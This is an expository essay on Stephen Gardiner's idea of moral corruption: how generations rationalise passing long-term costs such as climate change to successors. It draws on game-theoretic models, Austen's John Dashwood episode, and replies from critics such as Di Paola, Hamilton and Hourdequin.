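# Moral corruption in intergenerational problems: how people rationalise inaction on long-term risks

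## Why is it easy for one generation to pass costs to the next?

In the ethics of long-term problems, moral corruption means distorted thinking or talk that weakens or hides a moral claim, and that people favour because it suits their wishes. It does not refer to bribery. This sense of the term comes from Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington who has written about climate change since the early 2000s. He uses it to help explain how people can know that their conduct endangers future generations, say they care, and carry on much as before.

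One generation can easily pass costs to the next partly because influence runs only forward in time. People alive now can make life much worse for those who come long after them, but those later people cannot reward them for restraint or punish them for failing to show it. Gardiner uses the term "intergenerational buck-passing" for cases where a generation takes benefits now and leaves the costs to its successors.

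### Climate change as a perfect moral storm

Gardiner's first case was climate change. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, borrowed an image from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught in three converging storms. A perfect moral storm is a problem in which several obstacles to ethical action meet and reinforce one another. He described three. The global obstacle is that greenhouse gases from any country help to warm the whole planet, and there is no world government to make every country cut its emissions. The intergenerational obstacle is that much of the harm arrives long after the emissions. The theoretical obstacle is that moral and political theories are poorly suited to the questions climate change raises, such as how to act under scientific uncertainty, or what anyone owes to people whose existence depends on choices made today. Gardiner (2026),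 in *We Never Had Paris*, a critique of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, adds an ecological obstacle, since the problem also crosses species boundaries.

Gardiner originally defined a perfect storm as an "unusual" convergence of harmful factors. He has since dropped the word, partly because readers could take it to mean "unlikely". In *Paris in a Stormy Climate* (2026), he suspects that such problems will become central to human experience over the next few centuries. Plausible examples, in his view, include nuclear waste, soil erosion, ocean acidification, financial deregulation and artificial intelligence.

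Gardiner regards the intergenerational obstacle as the dominant one in the climate case. Burning coal or oil yields energy straight away, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. He cites an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 15 to 40 per cent of a pulse of the gas remains there for more than 1,000 years. Sea levels will go on rising for centuries at least, as the deep ocean warms and ice sheets melt.

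Gardiner argues that the delay still matters, though some people doubt this because large impacts may come soon. He cites work by Thiery and colleagues (2021) on how many extreme events people will live through. People who were older than 55 in 2020, including many of those who now make the decisions, will see relatively little change in the frequency of such events over their lifetimes. Children who were under ten that year face about a fourfold increase, even if warming stops at 1.5°C.

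### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists and scholars of international relations usually describe climate change in another way, as a prisoner's dilemma: a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off as a result. Where the parties share a common resource, the usual name is the tragedy of the commons. Gardiner states the dilemma for polluters in two claims, which in slightly shortened form run:

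- **PD1.** It is collectively rational to cooperate. Each agent prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which no one does.
- **PD2.** It is individually rational not to restrict one's own pollution. Each agent prefers to go on polluting, whatever the others do.

Suppose two neighbouring countries can each build a factory that benefits the builder by 2 and harms the other country by 5. If neither builds, both stay at 0. If both build, each gains 2 and loses 5, ending at −3. Both countries therefore prefer neither building to both building, which is PD1. But a country that builds gets 2 instead of 0 if its neighbour doesn't build, and −3 instead of −5 if its neighbour does. Each country is therefore better off by 2 if it builds, whatever the other does, which is PD2.

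Countries can often escape from such traps. They can sign a treaty that fines any country 3 for building a factory, so that building one leaves it 1 worse off. Both have a selfish reason to sign, because both prefer 0 to −3. Even without a formal fine, countries that also depend on each other for trade and security can penalise a polluter in those areas. On this view, climate policy lacks an enforcement system strong enough to cover the whole world. Such a system is hard to build, but in principle everyone should want it.

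### The Pure Intergenerational Problem

Gardiner's alternative replaces the neighbour with a successor. He imagines a line of generations that never coexist, and calls their predicament the Pure Intergenerational Problem. Its two claims resemble the earlier pair:

- **PIP1.** Cooperation is collectively rational for most generations. Almost all of them would rather see everyone restrict pollution than see everyone overpollute.
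- **PIP2.** It is individually rational for every generation not to cooperate. When its turn comes to decide, each generation prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

Suppose each generation can take a benefit worth 2 to itself, but doing so does damage worth 5 to every later generation. Suppose also, as in the model Gardiner uses in his recent papers, that each generation cares only about what happens in its own period, and can affect later generations but not earlier ones.

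| Generation | All restrain | All take the benefit | All others take it, this one restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Third | 0 | −8 | −10 |
| Fourth | 0 | −13 | −15 |

If every generation takes the benefit, generation *n* gains 2 and bears a cost of 5 for each generation before it, so its net payoff is 2 − 5(*n* − 1). The tenth generation's net payoff would be −43. Across the first four generations, the benefits add up to 8 and the costs to 30.

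Each generation still takes the benefit because doing so leaves it better off by 2, as the last two columns show in every row. The fourth generation, for example, has already lost 15 through its predecessors' choices and cannot recover any of it. It ends up at −13 if it takes the benefit and −15 if it doesn't.

As the first two columns show, the second, third and fourth generations would all prefer universal restraint, which would leave each of them at 0. The first generation has no predecessors to suffer from, so it ends at +2 and has no selfish reason to want a different arrangement. Both sides wanted the treaty in the two-country case, but here the generation that has to restrain itself first gains when restraint collapses.

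The second generation would have liked every generation to restrain itself, but the first has already acted, so 0 is no longer possible. The second now ends at −5 if it restrains itself and persuades all its successors to do the same, but at −3 if it takes the benefit, whatever they do. It is now in the first generation's position, as the earliest party to any deal still available, so it too prefers no deal. The third generation then faces the same choice. Gardiner describes this as a domino effect, in which the first generation's failure to comply leaves its successors with no self-interested reason to comply either.

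Damage inherited from earlier generations can also lead decent people to pass costs on, because it makes doing so easier to justify. Gardiner argues in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017) that a generation facing severe harm of this kind may rightly feel entitled, in self-defence, to impose otherwise unacceptable burdens on later generations. For instance, it might burn more fossil fuel to survive a disaster that its predecessors caused.

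### Why threats and bargains fail

When generations never meet, the later one cannot return favours to the earlier one or punish it for passing on costs. If the second generation retaliated by taking the benefit for itself, it would harm the third generation rather than the first.

Conditional promises fail for a similar reason. The philosopher Kevin Sauvé argued that if each generation will save for the next only if the previous ones have saved, none will ever start. Theories that ground morality in mutual advantage hold that people have duties only under arrangements from which each of them gains. In *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999), Gustaf Arrhenius observed that the present generation gains nothing by saving and that future generations cannot threaten it. Such theories therefore seem to permit the living to run down the world's resources whenever it benefits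 them, a result Arrhenius called counterintuitive.

Some writers call this an "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma". Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, rejects the label because the intergenerational problem differs in structure from a prisoner's dilemma, with serious consequences for policy. Between countries, the lack of an enforcement system is largely a practical obstacle that new institutions can remove. Generations that do not coexist cannot set up such a system together. A treaty among today's governments may stop them from polluting one another but still leave them free to pass pollution on to future generations.

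### What overlap changes

Real generations overlap, which gives the young some power over the old. In the example, suppose the second generation is already adult when the first chooses, and the first will later rely on it for care worth 3. The second can threaten to withhold that care if the first takes the benefit. Taking the benefit would then leave the first generation with 2 − 3 = −1, so the first does better to forgo it.

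Joseph Heath's *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) builds a formal reply to Sauvé on the fact that generations overlap. It models saving as a repeated game among players with limited but overlapping lives. In this game, self-interest alone rules out policies that run resources down, provided that players expect their successors to act rationally too. Pensions show that the young have this kind of leverage over the old, even if they don't use it. In Heath's account, the baby boomers had underfunded the Canada Pension Plan so heavily that many of them came to expect younger workers to abandon it.

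Overlap between generations therefore weakens the pure problem, but how much depends on how long the harm takes to arrive. In Heath's model, investment produces its benefit in the next stage, though he notes that a more realistic version would allow for longer delays. If the damage in the worked example began with the third generation instead of the second, the second would lose nothing by the first's choice and would have no selfish reason to withhold care over it. The third generation could in turn punish the second for failing to protect it, and so on, but each link in this chain holds only if people foresee the harm and demand protection while they still have something to withhold. Self-interest alone is unlikely to sustain such a chain for a gas that stays in the air for a millennium.

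Gardiner takes a similar view of overlap. In 2006 he discussed it only in a note, granting that it complicates the picture but denying that it resolves the basic problem. In his chapter *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009), he examines attempts by contract theorists, including David Gauthier and John Rawls, to link generations through some chain of connection, and finds them inadequate so far.

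Gardiner uses the term "tyranny of the contemporary" for the standing threat that each generation will exploit its power over those that follow. The Pure Intergenerational Problem is the most extreme form, and real cases are more complicated. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, Gardiner (2022) compares this threat to the tyranny of the majority in a democracy, a permanent possibility that institutions should guard against. He adds that any ethical theory that permits clear cases of this tyranny should be rejected for that reason alone.

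The model's generations care only about their own time, but Gardiner accepts that real people often care about their grandchildren and sometimes about strangers in the far future. His 2017 paper describes three things that could drive the tyranny. One is ruthlessness, in which a generation really is indifferent to everything beyond its own narrow interests. Another is shallowness, in which people mistake what is good even for themselves, for instance by consuming more than makes them happy. The third, which he thinks is the most important, is obliviousness. People may care about the future, but that concern has little effect on markets or on governments with three-to-five-year election cycles, so policy comes out as if no one cared. He concedes that whether people care enough for better institutions to make the difference is an empirical question.

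### From temptation to concealment

Perfectly ruthless people would take the benefit of 2, feel nothing about the cost of 5, and have little need to excuse themselves to one another. People who have a conscience, or who live among others who have one, can give up the benefit, keep it and accept the blame, or keep it and describe what they are doing in some other way. The last option is the easiest. The same moral concern that makes real generations better than those in the model therefore also gives them a motive to disguise what they do.

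Henry Shue (2017), in *Climate dreaming*, quotes Gardiner on how people justify passing costs to the next generation. Those who are tempted to do so, but want to avoid moral criticism from others or themselves, will be attracted to weak or deceptive arguments that seem to permit it. They will then examine these arguments less closely than they should, even if they never intend to lie.

The first generation in the example might defend its +2 by saying that no one has proved the figure of 5, that its descendants will be rich enough to cope, that a neighbouring country is really to blame, or that it has already set an ambitious target for its grandchildren to meet. Any of these claims could be true in a particular case. But the people making them would welcome them whether or not they were true, and the people with most reason to object have not yet been born. In *Climate Targets and Moral Corruption*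 (2023), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Gardiner describes this as a temptation to turn attention to other, less embarrassing questions.

Gardiner thinks that even the choice of model can help a generation hide that it is passing problems to the next. The standard prisoner's dilemma treats each country as a single lasting agent, so it assumes that today's government faithfully represents citizens centuries from now. Gardiner finds this deeply implausible, and notes that it leaves the conflict between generations out of the analysis. That omission would suit a generation that wanted to pass its problems on, but economists may use the model for another reason, since treating a country as one agent also makes the mathematics simpler. An incentive to conceal something makes concealment more likely, but establishing whether it has happened requires other evidence.

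If moral corruption does occur, a generation can appear to take the problem seriously while it keeps exploiting its position. For example, it can negotiate weak agreements and celebrate them as great achievements. Gardiner wrote at the end of his 2006 paper that earlier generations can then take advantage of the future without admitting it to others or, perhaps more importantly, to themselves.

In 2006 he listed eight "possible strategies" people use to manage this: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. *We Never Had Paris* repeats the same eight in the same order twenty years later. He doesn't define the strategies in either list, and he offers them as examples, so there may be others.

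Gardiner discusses only a few of these forms of moral corruption at any length. In 2006 he wrote that listing them was probably enough to make his main point, and he discussed only selective attention. In 2026 he comments briefly on unreasonable doubt, delusion and false witness, then turns to pandering. He focuses on what he calls shadow solutions, policies that leaders present as solving the whole problem but that serve only the narrower concerns of those with power now. His main charge in the 2023 blog essay is complacency, though he does not define it there either.

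## What is moral corruption?

Gardiner leaves his eight strategies mostly undefined, but he does define moral corruption itself. The definition comes in his 2011 book *A Perfect Moral Storm*, which shares its title with the 2006 paper. Marcello Di Paola (2013), in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, quotes it in full. Gardiner takes the idea from Immanuel Kant and splits it into five parts:

- (a) Moral corruption is a tendency to rationalise.
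- (b) It casts doubt on whether moral claims are valid, or on how strict they are.
- (c) It does this by seeking to "pervert their status and substance".
- (d) It aims to make the claims fit our wishes and inclinations better.
- (e) It "destroys the characteristics in virtue of which we respect them".

Rationalising, in part (a), means finding reasons for what one already wants to do or believe. People can have this tendency without always giving in to it. Gardiner describes the threat as persistent and says it becomes extreme in a perfect moral storm.

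Part (b) covers two kinds of doubt. Someone who doubts a claim's validity asks whether the duty exists at all, for instance whether anyone can owe anything to people not yet born. Someone who doubts its strictness accepts the duty but thinks it can wait, or that a token effort will do. Doubts about strictness are more comfortable because the doubter can still believe he does his duty.

In part (c), the substance of a claim is what it requires, such as a sum of money or a cut in emissions. Its status is the kind of claim it is and how much weight it carries against others. A person who starts to think of a debt as a gift has changed its status, even if the sum stays the same. In part (d), these changes all bring the claim closer to what the person already wanted. People can drift towards a convenient conclusion without planning to, although the word "aims" makes this sound deliberate. Part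 (e) is the result. People respect moral demands partly because they hold even when they are inconvenient, which is no longer true of a demand that people weaken whenever it is inconvenient.

The wording follows a passage in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, published in 1785. Kant thought that ordinary people can tell right from wrong without help from philosophers. But their needs and desires conflict with duty, so they begin to question whether its laws are really valid, or so strict, and try to adapt them to their wishes. Kant called this a "natural dialectic". By "dialectic" he meant reasoning that produces plausible illusions, and this one is natural because people fall into it without training. According to *Kant on Misology and the Natural Dialectic*, Kant thought that people need moral philosophy because everyday moral reasoning cannot protect them from this.

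Gardiner borrows Kant's description without requiring readers to accept the rest of Kant's ethics. He wants people with very different moral theories to be able to recognise the problem, and he gives this as a reason for avoiding an overly precise definition. His book also describes moral corruption more broadly in places, but as Di Paola points out, it concentrates on corruption of the understanding, meaning the way people think and talk.

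### John Dashwood's promise

Gardiner's main example is the second chapter of Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* (1811). Henry Dashwood is dying. His estate, Norland, must pass to John, his son by his first marriage, and then to John's young son, so Henry can't use it to provide for his second wife and their three daughters. The four women will have £10,000 between them. Henry asks John to look after them, and John promises to do everything in his power to make them comfortable.

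John is already well off, and Norland will bring him another £4,000 a year. He decides to give his three half-sisters £1,000 each, which adds up to nine months of this new income. He is pleased with the plan for several days before his wife, Fanny, hears of it.

Fanny first attacks the promise itself. She argues that half-sisters are hardly relations and that Henry was probably light-headed when he asked. John replies that he gave his word and must keep it, but he adds that his father named no particular sum. Fanny immediately agrees that he must do something for the women, as long as it isn't £3,000.

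Fanny warns that the money can never come back, and starts to speak of restoring it to their son, Harry. John picks up the idea, reflecting that Harry may one day regret the loss, especially if he has a large family. He cuts the gift from £3,000 to £1,500, or £500 for each sister. He justifies the cut by appealing to a competing duty, that of a father to his child. The duty is real, but Harry is the heir to Norland and hardly needs the money.

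Fanny praises John's generosity and tells him to consider what he can afford, not what the women may expect. He can easily afford £1,500, so the couple turn to whether the women need it. John notes that each sister will have about £3,000 when their mother dies. Fanny adds that they will do well if they marry and can live comfortably together if they don't, so by her account they won't need help either way. John now proposes to pay their mother £100 a year for life instead of giving the sisters £1,500.

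An annuity of £100 a year would cost as much as the £1,500 gift only if Mrs Dashwood lived another fifteen years. John doubts that she will live half that long, so he expects to pay less than £750. Fanny points out that Mrs Dashwood is healthy and barely forty. She recalls that her own mother hated having to pay annuities to three old servants. The couple agree that a regular payment takes away a man's independence and earns him no thanks. John settles on occasional presents of £50 and decides that this is better for the women too, because they would only spend more if they could count on a larger income.

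**From £50 to fish and game.** Fanny then reinterprets the promise, saying that Henry never meant John to give any money. She claims he had in mind help with finding a small house and moving the women's things, and presents of fish and game in season. She adds that the women will have £500 a year, with no carriage and hardly any servants, so they will be better able to give something to John. John says he now clearly understands his father's request and will "strictly fulfil" it.

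John still thinks of giving the women a little furniture as well as fish and game. Fanny reminds him that they already have the china, plate and linen from their old house, including a breakfast set far too handsome for any home they can afford. She also argues that John owes Henry no particular gratitude, because Henry would have left the women nearly everything if he could. John concludes that doing more than a neighbour would do is "absolutely unnecessary, if not highly indecorous". Three chapters later the women take a cottage in Devonshire, and John is sincerely upset that it is too far away for him even to help with the move.

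Doubts about whether the promise is valid have very little effect in this conversation. John believes throughout that he must keep his word, but he gives way on how much it requires of him. Fanny also turns the promise from a debt to his father into a favour to his sisters, first by calling him generous and later by insisting that whatever he gives should be at his own discretion. By the end, John has reversed the original demand and thinks it would be improper to give them the money.

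Several of the couple's arguments appeal to things that do matter, such as a child's future or prudence with money. The abstract for Gardiner's talk *Jane Austen vs Climate Economics* describes this as typical of the most sophisticated corruption, which co-opts values that people ought to respect. Gardiner calls one version "creative myopia". A person defends an action with strong moral reasons, but they support it only because she has already ruled out better options, and her motives for doing so are ones the same reasons condemn. John's argument for the £50 presents fits this description. If he cared most about his sisters' security, he would give them the £3,000, which he has stopped considering.

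Austen wrote the scene to leave readers in no doubt about the couple. Poovey (2019), in *Ideological Contradictions*, describes how Austen creates the irony through free indirect discourse, in which the narrator gives a character's opinion in the character's own exaggerated terms. When the narrator says that losing £3,000 would impoverish little Harry "to the most dreadful degree", readers recognise Fanny's voice and discount the claim.

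Gardiner accepts that Austen designed the case to show moral corruption, but he argues that we should be worried if our own debates strongly resemble it. A resemblance is a good reason to re-examine an argument, but it can't show that anyone in a real debate is corrupt. Real debates have no narrator to tell us what people owe, and sometimes the person arguing for the smaller sum is right.

### Mistakes, weakness, lies and self-deception

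Because Gardiner keeps his definition loose, drawing its borders means going further than he does. Changing John's story helps.

If a lawyer had wrongly told John that the women had £50,000, and John had then sent them only fish and game, he would have made an honest mistake and corrected it on learning the truth. Honest mistakes can also happen to save people money, but in a case of moral corruption, the saving helps to explain why the person holds the belief.

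Suppose instead that John had gone on believing that he owed £3,000 but never got round to paying. Most people would call that weakness of will. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Holton, Di Paola distinguishes weakness of will, which is failing to stick to an intention, from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Di Paola imagines someone who thinks that, given climate change, it would be best not to have children, but who intends to have them and does. That person is akratic but not weak-willed.

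Austen's John has the opposite problem. He drops his intention as soon as Fanny pushes him, but he never acts against his judgement, because his judgement changes too. Gardiner also allows for people who behave badly even though they fully understand what is right, because they don't want to do it.

John would have been lying if he had privately believed he owed the money but told his stepmother that Henry had asked only for presents of game. In the novel he seems to believe everything he says. It is less clear whether Fanny believes what she says. Lies can help to corrupt an audience, and Gardiner includes false witness among the strategies he describes. But he is much more concerned with John than with Fanny, because he is mainly interested in whether decision-makers accept bad arguments.

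Moral corruption is most similar to self-deception, in which a person comes to believe something against good evidence because he would like it to be true. *Climate dreaming* describes moral corruption similarly, as intellectual sloth that serves self-interest and lets people settle for a comforting false conclusion. Sloth fits John, who checks nothing, better than Fanny, who works hard at her arguments.

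Self-deception and moral corruption can each occur without the other. People deceive themselves about their health or their marriages, where there may be no moral claim to weaken. Someone who has grown up hearing that future generations will be rich enough to cope may repeat this without deceiving themselves, even if the idea spread because it suited the people who first took it up.

This matters to Gardiner because his main subject is public debate. Christopher Preston, another philosopher, worried that talk of moral corruption would put off well-meaning scientists who study geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. Gardiner replied that he was not accusing the scientists, and that sincere researchers can produce an argument that governments accept for worse reasons. He added that he cares more about how to fight moral corruption than about whom to blame for it.

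That reply avoids calling the scientists corrupt, but a debate has no wishes or inclinations, so part (d) of the definition still has to refer to people. Anyone who calls a debate corrupt should be able to say who wanted a claim to be weaker and how their wishes affected which arguments spread.

### Does there have to be a promise?

Di Paola objects that John made his father a promise, but we, as individuals, never promised to look after distant people or the rest of nature. Gardiner had already acknowledged this difference in his book and set it aside, on the grounds that duties of global and intergenerational justice probably don't depend on consent.

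Gardiner gave a fuller answer in 2013. He first pointed out that governments had promised, in the United Nations climate convention, to protect current and future generations and to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Nearly every country ratified the convention, and in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 the leading nations interpreted its goal as a limit of 2°C of warming. This works as a reply about governments, but it does less to answer Di Paola, who was writing about individuals, and it doesn't apply to long-term problems that have no treaty.

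Gardiner also gives a more general answer. He thinks that John would have had strong reasons to help even without a promise, and that Henry asked for one because of those reasons. Even Fanny seems to feel that she needs arguments for not helping. Gardiner imagines John telling his dying father that the money will be John's to use as he likes, whatever happens to his sisters. He argues that we would find this preposterous, and that saying the same to future people would be no better.

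Di Paola calls Gardiner's view of John's motives conjectural, and the novel partly supports this criticism. Austen writes that John was "affected by a recommendation of such a nature at such a time", and John recalls that he could hardly refuse. Neither remark suggests he had thought much about his responsibilities. Di Paola also points out that duties to close relatives are quite different from duties to humanity at large.

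Still, the objection does not damage the definition, which refers to moral claims in general. A person can rationalise his way out of a duty to rescue a drowning child even if he never promised to save anyone. But the objection does weaken the comparison, because John's promise and his own first reading of it give readers a figure of £3,000 against which to measure his retreat. Present generations have no agreed starting figure for what they owe the future, so it is harder to show that they have retreated from it.

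### How clear does the duty have to be?

Di Paola's deeper objection is that Gardiner assumes duties that philosophers dispute. Gardiner argues that existing moral theories cope badly with climate change, yet treats our duties as clear enough for people to corrupt. Di Paola cites Derek Parfit's non-identity problem as one reason for doubt. Large policy choices affect who is later born, so it is hard to say that a policy made people worse off if they would not have existed without it. Another reason is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that no single person's emissions make a significant difference. Di Paola adds that governments answer first to living citizens, and businesses to living shareholders, so their short horizons may be partly justified.

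Gardiner replies that people can recognise clear wrongs without a complete theory. He quotes John Rawls, who held that an answer can be clearly mistaken even when no better doctrine is available. Gardiner's standard example is the plainest form of intergenerational buck-passing. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on overall welfare, would condemn it because it does more harm than good. Others would call it unfair or callous. He also thinks anyone who limits a government's concern to two or three generations must explain why it would be acceptable for the government to severely harm the fourth.

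This reply succeeds for cases as stark as that one, but it becomes weaker as the moral question gets harder, for instance when two countries disagree about which of them should cut emissions faster. Moral corruption weakens a claim that already has some force, so someone who makes the accusation has to argue separately that the duty exists.

Clive Hamilton (2014), in *Moral Collapse in a Warming World*, accepts that moral corruption is widespread but thinks Gardiner exaggerates the ethical confusion behind it. In Hamilton's view, we know with certainty what must be done to avoid enormous harm, and economic studies show that it can be done at modest cost. He attributes the public's continuing confusion to people who spread it deliberately and to voters and politicians who welcomed the excuse. He divides those responsible into people who tell lies, people who repeat them and people who let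 themselves be seduced by them.

Gardiner and Hamilton disagree less than it seems. Gardiner's 2026 response to his critics doesn't discuss Hamilton, but in 2013 Gardiner quoted a passage from his own book accepting that the broad outlines of what must be done are "relatively clear and well-known". Hamilton notes that the questions Gardiner considers unsettled include who should take responsibility and how to be fair between generations. Those questions can remain open even if it is clear that emissions must fall.

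Hamilton was also too confident in 2014 that warming of 4°C or more was likely. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 report, which Gardiner cites, gives a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 3.3°C by 2100 under current policies.

Hamilton has a point about the cause of the failure. If cutting emissions is cheap, the temptation to leave the cost to later generations explains less of the failure, and organised deception may explain more. A transition that is cheap for a whole economy can still ruin a coal company, which gives some people a strong motive to mislead the rest. Hamilton's version is also close to Kant's, since Kant's rationalisers know their duty before they start to argue with it.

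Di Paola thinks the duties are too uncertain for Gardiner's account to work, while Hamilton thinks they are too clear for uncertainty to be the problem. John's promise falls between the two views. He needs excuses because he knows he must help, and he can find them because he doesn't know exactly how much to give. Many duties to later generations may be similar, since people broadly agree that they should not leave a disaster behind but disagree about what avoiding one requires of them.

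Di Paola also doubts that clearer thinking would help much. On Gardiner's account, our main problem is that our motives are too short-sighted, and moral corruption works by shifting our judgement of what is best, so we can't rely on that judgement to resist it. Di Paola instead recommends "resolves", intentions that people form to stand firm against temptation and unwelcome information. For example, someone might resolve to grow food locally and refuse to reopen the question.

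Gardiner finds this too rigid. He thinks virtue should respond to reasons and new evidence, and that a resolve is useful only if we already know what to commit ourselves to. John's story gives some support to both views. If he had refused to discuss the £3,000 again, his sisters would have had their money, but the same stubbornness would have made him stick to a bad plan just as firmly.

### Corruption or ambivalence?

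Sometimes people do too little because they are torn. Marion Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, uses the philosopher David Wong's term "moral ambivalence" for cases where values conflict and it is unclear which should come first. Parents who worry about the climate may also want to support a child whose sport involves long journeys. A university may want to sell its fossil fuel investments but fear the financial and political consequences.

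Hourdequin grants that some moral corruption is a deliberate effort to hide inaction. In other cases, she argues, it may reflect ambivalence. She describes three patterns among people who want ambitious climate action and have some power to bring it about:

- **The Handoff Approach.** Older people describe the crisis at length and then tell the young that their generation can solve it. A lecturer may mean this to be inspiring, but it lets him express serious concern while avoiding the disruption of working for change now.
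- **Actively Reproducing the Status Quo.** People who care about the climate still train the next generation to fit into existing institutions and ways of life, partly because they value these and fear large changes.
- **"There is no alternative" thinking.** People excuse the gap between their values and their practices by calling change impossible. An official might insist, for example, that renewable energy can never replace fossil fuels.

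Gardiner agrees with much of this. He sees the Handoff Approach and "there is no alternative" thinking in conventional attitudes to the Paris Agreement. He is less convinced by the remaining pattern. He observes that people in a rich country help to reproduce the status quo from the moment they get out of bed, so their participation is part of the problem's structure and need not reveal any ambivalence.

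He also questions whom Hourdequin has in mind, since people with the power to contribute could mean billionaires or most adults who can vote. And he worries that too much attention to one's own inner conflicts could itself become a form of moral corruption if it distracts people from economic structures and the large fossil fuel producers.

These replies mostly concern what to do about ambivalence, and they don't settle how often people who look corrupt are just torn. Gardiner concedes that ambivalence often reflects genuine uncertainty and deep structural barriers to change, so he can't treat every hesitation as a rationalisation. But a critic can't dismiss the charge of corruption just by naming a real value on the other side, because John had one too in his fondness for his son.

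Ambivalence and corruption can also be stages of the same decision. A mother is ambivalent if she flies her child to a distant competition but admits she is unsure whether she can justify the flight. If she then tells herself that the airline's carbon offsets cancel the harm, and avoids checking whether they do, she has started to rationalise.

Hourdequin notes that all three of her patterns tend to resolve the conflict in favour of the status quo. People who bent the claim to suit their wishes, as in part (d) of Gardiner's definition, would be expected to do the same, but habit or an honest fear of making things worse could also produce this result. Her objection therefore shows that corruption cannot be inferred from inaction alone, but not that the inaction is innocent. Deciding whether it is innocent requires evidence about how people reached their conclusions.

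## How do distraction, complacency and selective attention keep a risk out of view?

People can neglect a long-term risk without disputing anything about it. They may be busy with something else (distraction), think only about the parts of the problem that make waiting look sensible (selective attention), or see that someone is working on it and stop worrying (complacency). Gardiner lists these three terms but does not define them.

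How much blame such people deserve depends partly on why they weren't paying attention. In *Vices of inattention*, the philosopher Kathie Jenni (2003) argued that inattention helps explain why people routinely betray moral commitments they really hold. It ranges from what she calls simple inattention, an unmotivated lack of focus, to wilful self-deception. Philosophers had written a great deal about self-deception, but Jenni thought simple inattention was more common and at least as important in explaining ordinary moral failure.

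Jenni doesn't excuse simple inattention, because it hides people's responsibilities to prevent harm. But nobody can attend to everything, so she proposes that, at a minimum, people should attend to apparent violations of their own moral values when they are personally implicated, can affect the outcome, and have come across clues that something is wrong.

Suppose an engineer sends a town council a report warning that its old sea wall may fail. One councillor never learns that the report exists, so nothing prompts her to look into the wall. A second knows about the report but leaves it unread among his other papers. On Jenni's account, he has failed in a duty because he votes on repairs and has been warned. A third leaves it unread because she suspects it will cost the town money. All three know equally little about the wall, but only the third fits Gardiner's definition of moral corruption,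 because only her ignorance serves her wishes.

Georgi Gardiner argues in *Attunement* that groups, like individuals, can have virtues and vices of attention. A council's agenda, its deadlines and the statistics it collects largely determine what its members discuss, so the council can ignore a sea wall for years even if every member would worry about it when asked.

### Distraction

People are distracted from a long-term risk when they turn their attention to another issue, usually one that is more vivid or has a nearer deadline. Distraction is comfortable because someone busy with another serious matter doesn't feel idle and never has to decide that the neglected risk is unimportant.

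The competing issue may be a deliberate diversion. If the mayor starts a public row about the football stadium the day before he expects the engineer's report on the sea wall, he may be trying to keep the sea wall out of the news. But if the hospital burns down that day, the council is right to deal with the fire first. Psychologists have tested whether one worry pushes out another, but even if it does, that wouldn't show that anyone planned the distraction.

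A crowded agenda becomes a weaker excuse over time. Long-term risks rarely have a date by which someone must act, so another year's delay can look reasonable every year. A council that puts off the sea wall because of the fire should be able to say when it will return to the wall. The fire no longer explains the delay if the council never does so but still finds time for the stadium.

Gardiner makes a similar comparison for climate policy. In 2006 he described the United States as distracted by the threat of global terrorism. But he also pointed out that governments had made little progress on climate change in the 1990s, when it was already a prominent issue and international relations were much more favourable. He concluded that distraction and other problems of that period did not seem enough to explain the inaction. The comparison suggests that a crowded agenda isn't the full explanation,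 but it doesn't show that anyone used terrorism as a diversion.

People can also stop paying attention to a risk when no other issue competes with it. In *Interview with Professor Stephen M. Gardiner on climate change and philosophy* (Conrad, Garland and Shoval, 2021), Gardiner recalled a period when smoke from forest fires covered Seattle and the authorities told residents to stay indoors for a week. Within a month or two of the smoke clearing, people had largely gone back to normal. Gardiner said that everyone, himself included, has a short attention span. This looks like simple inattention, but it may still be a failure by Jenni's standard, since a week of smoke is a very strong clue.

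Even work on a problem can distract people from it. Gardiner argues that the Paris Agreement has absorbed massive amounts of time and energy. He compares limited climate action to "a piece of cheese on a string", which keeps concerned people engaged in the process and distracted from what is happening elsewhere. A negotiator may spend years on the wording of an agreement and have little time left to check whether emissions are falling. This can happen unintentionally, because agreements among nearly 200 countries take a long time to write.

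### Selective attention

Someone can read about climate change every day and still attend to it selectively, by looking only at the features that excuse inaction. Gardiner thought in 2006 that this was already familiar in practical politics. Many politicians, he wrote, emphasise scientific uncertainty, simple economic calculations and how much action would disrupt people's lives. They pay less attention to the scientific consensus and the conflict between generations, which make the duty to act clearer.

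One of his examples is a calculation with a high discount rate. Economists use a discount rate to shrink future costs by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5 per cent a year, £1,000 of damage a century from now counts as just under £8 today, compared with about £370 at 1 per cent. If a minister quotes only the £8, the arithmetic is correct, but the choice of rate has already excluded almost all of the harm from the debate.

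Selective attention is easier when a problem is complicated. Climate change raises hard questions about science, economics, international fairness and people not yet born, so someone looking for a reason to wait can usually find a real one. Focusing on that reason is comfortable because the person can be well informed and say nothing false, and may feel more responsible than people who want to act quickly.

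Selective attention can be an innocent result of specialisation. A scientist who studies glaciers has to leave out economics, and every model leaves out most of the world. The omission becomes suspicious when someone relies on the partial picture to make a decision that depends on the missing part, especially if others have already pointed out the gap.

### Do governments speak for future citizens?

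Gardiner's most ambitious example is the usual model of climate change as a bargaining problem between states. The model assumes, in the words of the 2006 paper, that each country represents its citizens "in perpetuity". If so, a country that blocks climate action harms the people it represents, and self-interest alone should make governments want an enforceable treaty. But if governments favour the people alive now, a treaty may serve those people well and still fail later generations. Anyone who takes the assumption for granted will find this failure hard to see.

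In a note, Gardiner adds that each generation faces two commons problems. One is between countries that represent all their citizens, present and future. The other is between countries that represent only their current citizens, and solving it would probably require much smaller cuts in emissions.

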